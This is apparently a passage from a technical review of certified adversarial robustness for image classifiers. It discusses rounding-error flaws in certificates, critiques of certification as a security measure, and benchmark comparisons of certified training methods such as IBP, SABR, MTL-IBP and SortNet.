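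Mangal and colleagues defend norms as a starting point. A rotated photograph is far from the original in any norm, but one can still certify a classifier over a range of rotation angles. One cannot certify over all images that "look the same to a person", because that phrase has no formal definition. One could train a second network to judge similarity, but an attacker might fool both networks at once.

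Certified accuracy is also a statistic about one set of images. For new images from the same distribution as the test set, Mangal and colleagues prove that under any attack that changes each image by at most ε in the certified norm, accuracy is, on average, at least the certified accuracy for that distribution. The theorem assumes that images of different classes are at least 2ε apart and that a change of up to ε never alters an image's correct label.

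Certified accuracy on a finite test set only estimates certified accuracy on the distribution the images came from. By Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on sampling error, the two differ by at most 1.4 points with 95% confidence for 10,000 images, and by at most six points for 500. This bound does not apply to images from a different source, such as another camera or country. Certificates for the old images remain true, but a smaller share of the new images may be certified, and more of the predictions on them may be wrong.

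### Rounding errors

The proofs behind both families use real numbers, whereas computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits and round the rest. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics*, show that this can make a smoothing certificate badly wrong. Their example has a single input x, and the base classifier returns class 1 if

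(x − a) + a = x, with a = 210/255

In real arithmetic, subtracting a from x and adding it back always gives x, so the test always succeeds. On a computer, rounding can change the last digits of x. If x comes from adding noise to a, rounding has usually removed those digits already and the test succeeds. If x comes from adding noise to 0, the test succeeds 46% of the time. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 votes, the standard procedure certifies class 1 within a radius of 1.9 around a, but the smoothed classifier returns class 0 at the point 0, which is 0.82 from a.

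The certificate fails because smoothing relies on neighbouring images having nearly the same noisy copies, but in floating point the last digits of a noisy copy can show which image it came from. Voráček and Hein estimate that for many CIFAR-10 images there is another image, within 2/255 at every pixel, that could have produced fewer than one in a million of the first image's noisy copies.

One classifier built from linear layers and ReLUs has 100% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, sorted into two classes. Every one of these images has an adversarial example within a distance of 1, so the certificates are false. A dishonest company could combine such a classifier with an ordinary network so that the false certificates appear only on a known test set.

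Voráček and Hein fix the problem by rounding every noisy pixel value to a coarse grid, the usual 256 levels extended on both sides. They use random integers to draw the rounded values directly from a table of precisely computed probabilities. The rounding counts as the first step of the base classifier, and the theorem allows any base classifier, so the radius formula still applies. In the one-input example, the certified radius falls to 0.6, which is correct. Another possible fix, treating rounding as a tiny attack and proving the base network robust to it, fails for deep networks because the available upper bounds on how much they can amplify a change are 10³⁰ or more.

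The repair adds almost no time to certifying images if the same noise is reused for the whole test set. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 9.82 seconds without the repair, 9.87 seconds with the repair and reused noise, and 31.70 seconds with the repair and new noise for each image. Reusing the noise leaves each certificate valid with the same probability, but one unlucky sample can then affect many images. On networks trained by Salman and colleagues, the repair changed certified accuracy by at most 0.2 points at every radius above zero. Rounding therefore seems to have had little effect on published results, though similar accuracies don't prove that every old certificate was valid.

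Rounding errors can also make box-based verifiers report invalid proofs. In the two-neuron network used earlier, the linear bound on the margin at ε = 1 is exactly 0, and a proof requires a positive bound. An error of one unit in the last digit could make the bound positive, and the verifier would then wrongly report a proof. The mistake would be harmless here because the true minimum is 1, but if the true minimum were 0, the certificate would be false. Voráček and Hein report that others have found false certificates from exact solvers. These include Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, found adversarial examples inside the certified radius of unaltered test images.

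The usual way to handle rounding errors is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the computed interval always contains the exact one. Interval bound propagation is well suited to this because it already computes both bounds for each neuron. Voráček and Hein say that verifiers based on relaxations can be made sound in this way, and often are in practice. A complete guarantee must also account for rounding errors when the network itself runs.

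Ordinary programming errors can do as much damage. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes three exploitable flaws in a published certifier based on a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a network's output can change as its input changes. Two were bugs and the third came from floating-point arithmetic. One bug made the computed constant too small for networks with small weights, so someone could publish a fragile model that the program would certify as robust. The proposed replacement avoids floating-point numbers and has a computer-checked proof that its code is correct.

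### Whether certificates make a model secure

Cullen and colleagues argue that today's certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". They begin with the certificate for a single image, which gives a distance within which the prediction stays the same but doesn't show whether the prediction is right or whether someone has already altered the image. A classifier that always returns the same class can certify every image, and an adversarial example can also have a certificate.

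On a test set the correct labels are known, so certified accuracy counts only correct predictions and gives a lower bound on accuracy under attack. In use the labels are unknown, but Mangal and colleagues argue in their earlier paper that a certificate still helps if the attacker can change an image by at most ε. Suppose the system receives an altered image and certifies its prediction within ε. The original image is within ε of the altered one, so the network would have given it the same prediction. A certified adversarial example can therefore mislead the system only if the attacker exceeds ε or the network was already wrong about the original.

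Cullen and colleagues accept this guarantee for an attacker with a known limit, but doubt that real attackers stay within one. Certified accuracy at ε also doesn't account for forced rejections. If the system rejects images it can't certify, an attacker can force a rejection by moving an image halfway towards the nearest change of class. The system is sure to answer only if the prediction is constant within 2ε of the original image and the verifier can certify the altered image.

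Another of their premises is that certificates help attackers by showing where adversarial examples can't be, which narrows the search. They recommend giving certificates only to trusted users. Withholding certificates may slow an attacker who can only query the model, but anyone who has the weights can compute them. Even with the narrower search, an attacker can't find an adversarial example inside a region that a valid certificate covers.

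The objection that norms don't match real attacks is harder to answer. Mangal and colleagues defend robustness within a norm as a minimum requirement, since a network that fails on invisible changes is unlikely to be safe against visible ones. They also cite evidence that it can improve robustness to other kinds of change. But meeting a minimum requirement doesn't make a network secure, which is the point of the position paper's title.

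Cullen and colleagues also warn that the word "guarantee" may lead companies to neglect other protections. They consider the objection that partial protection is better than none, but argue that a false sense of security could cancel the benefit. This is plausible, but they support it by analogy with differential privacy, where the appearance of protection can become advertising. They don't cite a study of people who use certificates.

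Their last concern is that users can't easily tell which method suits them, because papers seldom compare memory, running time and the potential for parallel computation across families of methods. The annual verification competition compares box-based verifiers but leaves out smoothing. A radius of 2 also means little unless one knows how far apart the images of different classes are.

Mangal and colleagues agree that speed matters, and argue that certification is most useful when training prepares the network for a fast certifier. By that standard, the usual benchmark can rank the wrong network higher. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the MTL-IBP network has higher certified accuracy than the IBP network under branch and bound, but intervals, the fastest certifier, can't certify any of the MTL-IBP network's predictions.

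## How the box-based methods compare when tuned alike

Retraining and recertifying every competing method takes a lot of compute, so most papers compare their new results with figures copied from older papers. The copied figures often come from different verifiers, time limits and training schedules, and researchers tend to tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. Mao and colleagues add that published results are usually the best of three training runs, and this selection alone can decide which method ranks higher. They repeated their training of MTL-IBP, which uses a weighted average of an attack loss and an interval bound loss, and found that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 had a standard deviation of 0.37 points. The best of three such runs beats the average by about 0.3 points, which is more than the published lead of MTL-IBP over STAPS, an earlier method.

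Researchers also tune for different goals. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the CTBENCH benchmark maximised certified accuracy, De Palma and colleagues maximised the sum of natural and certified accuracy, and most other papers omit their tuning goal.

### One library for every method

CTBENCH puts six certified training methods in one program: IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR, TAPS, STAPS and MTL-IBP. Mao and colleagues trained the same network, CNN7, with each method, and certified all the networks with the verifier MN-BaB and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Every method minimises a loss of the form

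(1 − w) · (loss on clean images) + w · (the method's own loss) + penalties

The search covered w, the penalty on large weights, the training radius and some method-specific settings. Published settings often led to overfitting, so the penalty on large weights was increased until training accuracy roughly matched validation accuracy.

CTBENCH also identified two faults in how earlier programs handled batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's inputs by their mean and variance. First, programs that saved memory by splitting a batch into parts and adding up the gradients computed the mean and variance separately for each part, so the statistics were as noisy as those of a small batch. Second, many programs computed the robust loss with long-run averages but the clean loss with the current batch's statistics. The two losses then belonged to slightly different networks, which made it impossible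 to train on a mixture of them. CTBENCH computes the statistics once, from the whole clean batch, and uses them for the attack and both losses. With this repair, a weight w below 1 improved both accuracies at small radii.

It is hard to say how much the repair contributes, because it also makes new settings possible. For IBP on MNIST at 0.3, certified accuracy rose from the published 93.10% to 93.18% with the same settings in the new library, and to 93.80% after tuning, so most of this gain came from tuning. Kaulen and colleagues later kept the older conventions for batch normalisation and still outperformed CTBENCH in most settings, which also suggests that tuning matters more than the repair.

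On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, IBP's certified accuracy rose from the published 52.85% to 55.99%, and MTL-IBP's rose from 63.24% to 64.41%. The new IBP network reaches 54.22% when verified with interval bounds alone, so up to 1.8 points of IBP's gain come from the stronger verifier. MTL-IBP's lead over IBP shrank from 10.4 to 8.4 points. At large radii the lead almost disappeared, falling from 0.52 to 0.10 points on MNIST at 0.3 and from 0.47 to 0.13 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

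At 8/255, all six methods certified between 32.59% and 35.41% of test images. Only CROWN-IBP was clearly behind. The other five averaged between 34.89% and 35.32% over three runs, with standard deviations of 0.18 to 0.62 points, so retraining could easily change their order. The newer methods still have higher natural accuracy, with MTL-IBP reaching 54.28% compared with 48.51% for IBP.

The claim that newer methods lose their lead therefore holds mainly at large radii. On TinyImageNet, MTL-IBP led IBP by 8.2 points in the published figures and by 7.9 in CTBENCH. Some of the gains in certified accuracy also came with lower natural accuracy. At 2/255, MTL-IBP, SABR and STAPS each fell one to three points below their published natural accuracy, and CROWN-IBP fell four.

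CTBENCH did not tune every method equally well either. For SABR, which trains on a small box around an attack, Mao and colleagues mostly kept the published box size, and the only other sizes they tried were larger. On TinyImageNet they used a subselection ratio λ of 0.4, and SABR reached 30.58% natural and 20.96% certified accuracy, barely better than IBP. De Palma and colleagues had already reported 38.68% and 25.85% for SABR with λ = 0.01.

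Mao and colleagues compare their results with an adaptive form of randomized smoothing, which certified at most 51.98% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255 and 14.57% at 8/255. The comparison understates smoothing's performance at the smaller radius, where Salman and colleagues had certified 68.2% in 2019, though some of their networks used extra data. Mao and colleagues suspect that comparisons between smoothing methods have the same problems as those between box-based methods, and call for a similar benchmark for smoothing methods.

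### The same images defeat every method

Mao and colleagues counted how many of the six networks could be certified on each CIFAR-10 test image and compared the counts with those expected if the networks failed independently. In that case, all six would fail on only a few images.

| Radius | | Certified for no network | Certified for all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Observed | 2,350 | 4,311 |
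| 2/255 | Expected if independent | 35 | 507 |
| 8/255 | Observed | 5,206 | 2,268 |
| 8/255 | Expected if independent | 766 | 18 |

Some images are harder than others for any classifier, so some overlap between the methods' results is expected. But the overlap is large enough to suggest that the results depend more on the image than on the training method. The choice of verifier doesn't explain it, because a second branch-and-bound verifier, OVAL, disagreed with MN-BaB on only 15 of the 10,000 images at 2/255 and on nine at 8/255. Mao and colleagues suggest training networks on the easy images first.

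They also tested the networks on images with ordinary kinds of damage that none of the networks had seen in training. They divided each network's accuracy on damaged images by its accuracy on clean ones. By this measure, certified training did better than ordinary training on local damage such as blur, noise and pixelation, but worse on global changes such as brightness and contrast. This makes sense, because a change in brightness moves every pixel value far outside the box used in training. Networks with higher certified accuracy were not consistently better at handling damage.

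The measure favours certified training on CIFAR-10 because it divides by natural accuracy. A network with 50% natural accuracy that keeps nine tenths of it on damaged images classifies 45% of them correctly, while one with 91% natural accuracy that keeps only six tenths classifies 55% correctly.

### Comparing whole trade-offs

A training method can usually trade natural accuracy for certified accuracy, so comparing one network per method partly compares the researchers' preferences. Kaulen and colleagues compare Pareto fronts instead. One network dominates another if it is at least as good on both accuracies and better on at least one, and the Pareto front is the set of networks that no other dominates. For example, one of their SABR networks for 2/255 has 81.96% natural and 64.11% certified accuracy, so it dominates the SABR network in CTBENCH, which has 77.86% and 63.61%. Their MTL-IBP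 network has 79.10% and 64.61%. Neither it nor their SABR network dominates the other, so both can be on the front.

They searched for the fronts of IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP as follows.

1. Train ten networks with random settings and measure natural and certified accuracy, using fast incomplete verifiers.
2. Fit a statistical model that predicts both accuracies for untried settings and estimates how uncertain each prediction is.
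3. Train a network with the settings that the model expects to extend the front the most, and add the result to the data.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 100 networks.

This search covered settings that most papers leave at standard values, such as the optimiser, the number of epochs over which the radius grows, and the weight of the clean loss. They ran it three times for each method and benchmark and merged the results, training 3,600 networks in total across four methods and three main benchmarks. They then certified the best networks with α,β-CROWN, allowing 1,000 seconds per image.

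The table gives natural accuracy, then certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues chose up to two networks from each front to compare with earlier results, and the last column shows the one with the higher certified accuracy.

| Test and method | Earlier papers | CTBENCH | Pareto search |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10, 2/255** | | | |
| IBP | 66.84% / 52.85% | 67.49% / 55.99% | 69.18% / 55.99% |
| CROWN-IBP | 71.52% / 53.97% | 67.60% / 57.11% | 76.33% / 60.94% |
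| SABR | 79.24% / 62.84% | 77.86% / 63.61% | 80.15% / 64.44% |
| MTL-IBP | 80.11% / 63.24% | 78.82% / 64.41% | 79.87% / 64.54% |
| **CIFAR-10, 8/255** | | | |
| IBP | 48.94% / 34.97% | 48.51% / 35.28% | 50.98% / 35.35% |
| CROWN-IBP | 46.29% / 33.38% | 48.25% / 32.59% | 52.47% / 34.41% |
| SABR | 52.38% / 35.13% | 52.71% / 35.34% | 54.93% / 34.96% |
| MTL-IBP | 53.35% / 35.44% | 54.28% / 35.41% | 54.18% / 35.27% |
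| **TinyImageNet, 1/255** | | | |
| IBP | 25.92% / 17.87% | 26.77% / 19.82% | 32.12% / 21.60% |
| CROWN-IBP | 25.62% / 17.93% | 28.44% / 22.14% | 30.82% / 22.20% |
| SABR | 28.85% / 20.46% | 30.58% / 20.96% | 40.61% / 28.86% |
| MTL-IBP | 37.56% / 26.09% | 35.97% / 27.73% | 39.75% / 30.67% |

At the two small radii, only SABR and MTL-IBP networks are on the combined front of all four methods. SABR is better at high natural accuracy and MTL-IBP at high certified accuracy. The split is clear on TinyImageNet, where SABR's natural accuracy reaches 42.27% and MTL-IBP's certified accuracy reaches 30.67%. At 2/255, SABR's advantage at high natural accuracy is also fairly clear, but MTL-IBP's highest certified accuracy is only 0.12 points above SABR's (64.61% against 64.49%). Kaulen and colleagues count a difference as significant only if it exceeds half a point.

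At 8/255, all four methods contribute to the front. The two older methods have the highest natural accuracies, with 62.20% for an IBP network that has 28.33% certified accuracy and 61.43% for a CROWN-IBP network that has 28.72%. SABR and MTL-IBP offer modestly better trade-offs where certified accuracy is higher. The search may have disadvantaged SABR at this radius because it allowed no λ above 0.5. Müller and colleagues and Mao and colleagues had both used 0.7, and the SABR network in the table has λ = 0.5, the maximum allowed.

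CROWN-IBP gained the most from the search at 2/255. It trailed MTL-IBP in certified accuracy by nine points in the earlier papers and by fewer than four in the search. Its best networks at 2/255 were trained with the tighter linear bounds throughout and with part of the clean loss, which later training recipes had dropped. Kaulen and colleagues found that the weight of the clean loss was one of the most important settings for IBP too.

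Better tuning also helps at least as much as the teacher network used in CC-Dist and AD-CERT. On TinyImageNet, the tuned MTL-IBP network, which has no teacher, certifies 2.5 points more than the AD-CERT network in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, with almost the same natural accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the tuned SABR network with 81.96% natural accuracy is within half a point of the best reported CC-Dist network in both natural and certified accuracy. De Palma's controlled experiments did show a gain from the teacher, though, and the distillation methods might benefit just as much from a large search.

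### Tuning on the test images

For nearly all of these figures, the researchers chose their settings using accuracy on the same images that they report results for. De Palma says in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* that CC-Dist was tuned this way too, in line with earlier work, to keep the comparison fair. Each certificate remains valid, but certified accuracy on new images is likely to be lower than the published figure.

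To test the effect, Kaulen and colleagues set aside a random 20% of the CIFAR-10 training images, repeated the search at both radii using accuracy on those images to choose settings, and evaluated the resulting networks on the test set. The front tuned on the test set dominated the one tuned on the held-out images for every method at 2/255, and in almost all cases at 8/255. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated performance. They plot both sets of fronts but do not quantify the gap.

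Two effects could produce this gap. One is luck in which setting gets selected. Suppose 20 settings are equally good and their results vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.37 points, as for MTL-IBP above. The best of the 20 will then beat the average by about 0.7 points. Kaulen and colleagues saw signs of this when they retrained networks from the front with three random seeds and some of the new networks dominated others.

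The amount of training data may also contribute to the gap. Holding out a fifth of the training images leaves 40,000 instead of 50,000, and Kaulen and colleagues don't mention retraining on the full set with the chosen settings. If they didn't retrain, part of the gap comes from having less data and not from tuning on the test set, and the published figures are less inflated than the fronts suggest.

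This kind of inflation matters less for comparisons between methods when they all have the same search budget than when one gets hundreds of trials and another gets a handful.

### SortNet

SortNet, which Bohang Zhang and others introduced in 2022, still has higher certified accuracy at 8/255 (40.39%) than any of these networks. Its architecture limits how fast the output can change, so it doesn't need interval bounds on a ReLU network. Each neuron shifts its inputs, sorts their absolute values and takes a weighted sum, using weights whose absolute values total at most 1. None of these steps can produce a change larger than the largest change in the inputs, so changing every pixel value by up to ε changes each class score by at most ε, however many layers there are.

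The lead of the correct class over a rival can then shrink by at most 2ε. A network of this kind is provably robust at an image if

margin > 2ε

which is 0.063 at ε = 8/255. Checking this takes a single run of the network, whereas the ReLU networks at the same radius may need branch and bound.

SortNet has an advantage only on this test. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* collected the figures below from SortNet's original paper. I compare certified accuracy with the best result for a ReLU network in this section.

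| Test | SortNet | Best ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.40% | 94.00% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 56.94% | 65.20% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 40.39% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 18.18% | 30.67% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 9.54% | 14.12% |

De Palma notes that training on additional generated images further improves SortNet's result at 8/255. The ReLU networks in the table did not use such images.

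### Downscaled ImageNet

On ImageNet64, CC-Dist leads with an average of 28.62% natural and 14.12% certified accuracy. The best published figures for older methods are 16.23% and 8.73% for CROWN-IBP, and 15.96% and 6.13% for IBP.

Neither CTBENCH nor the Pareto search covers this dataset, so the older methods have not had equal tuning. The IBP figure predates the initialisation and penalties of Shi and colleagues. On TinyImageNet, better tuning and verification raised IBP's certified accuracy by nearly four points, so part of the gap on ImageNet64 may be due to weaker tuning and verification. Tuning the methods equally would take a lot of computation. De Palma reports that training one network takes up to about four days on one graphics card and certifying it takes up to about 12 days. At that rate, training alone would take more than three years of computing time per method in a search with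 300 trials.

### The stall at 8/255

Certified accuracy for ReLU networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has risen by less than one percentage point in five years. Shi and colleagues reported 34.97% with IBP in 2021, and the highest figure in 2026 is AD-CERT's 35.84%. Part of that gain is due to stronger verifiers. Natural accuracy has risen by about five points.

A better verifier would not end the stall, because the MTL-IBP network in CTBENCH withstands attacks on 36.02% of test images and is already certified on 35.41%, so even a perfect verifier would add at most 0.61 points. More regularisation doesn't help either. At 8/255, even the lightest penalty on large weights lowered IBP's certified accuracy from 35.28% to 34.36%, though such a penalty helped at the smaller radii. This suggests that the networks already underfit the training images.

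SortNet certifies about five points more on the same images, so the task itself is not yet the limit either. The six CTBENCH networks also suggest this. None of them is certified on more than 35.41% of the test images, but 47.9% of the images are certified for at least one of the six. No single classifier can simply combine these successes, but most of the extra images are evidently not impossible for a ReLU network.

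For any continuous function, there is a ReLU network that approximates it with almost exact interval bounds. SortNet computes a continuous function, so some ReLU network has nearly the same predictions and certificates. In principle, this rules out De Palma's suspicion that ReLU networks have fundamental limits at this radius. However, the network might have to be far larger than CNN7, and training might never find it.

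CNN7 can resist more attacks when it is trained adversarially. Mao and colleagues used a refined version of adversarial training to obtain a network with 78.95% natural accuracy that withstood attacks on 42.48% of images at 8/255, though nobody knows how many of those images are truly robust.

The evidence against interval bounds is stronger but indirect. At 8/255 the best networks depend heavily on them, and every method achieves results close to plain IBP's. Mao and colleagues found that none of the certified training methods could keep more neurons active on CIFAR-10 at a large radius, whereas adversarial training could. Yet ReLU methods that rely less on intervals, such as COLT and IBP-R, have done worse at 8/255, where both certify less than 28%.

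The problem probably lies in combining ReLU networks with interval bounds. Baader and colleagues proved, for example, that no ReLU network computes the maximum of two inputs with interval bounds that are exact on every box. A SortNet neuron can return the maximum directly, and its bound on the output change is then exact. ReLU networks can only get close to this by adding neurons, and training must keep the intervals of those neurons narrow too. At small radii, the errors in the bounds matter less, and the greater freedom of a ReLU network helps more than tight bounds do.

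This doesn't explain why SortNet has no advantage on MNIST at 0.3, where the radius is also large. The digits may be easy enough for both kinds of network. De Palma proposes training Lipschitz networks such as SortNet with an adversarially trained teacher. ReLU networks gained little from a teacher at 8/255, so the experiment would show whether a different architecture gains more.
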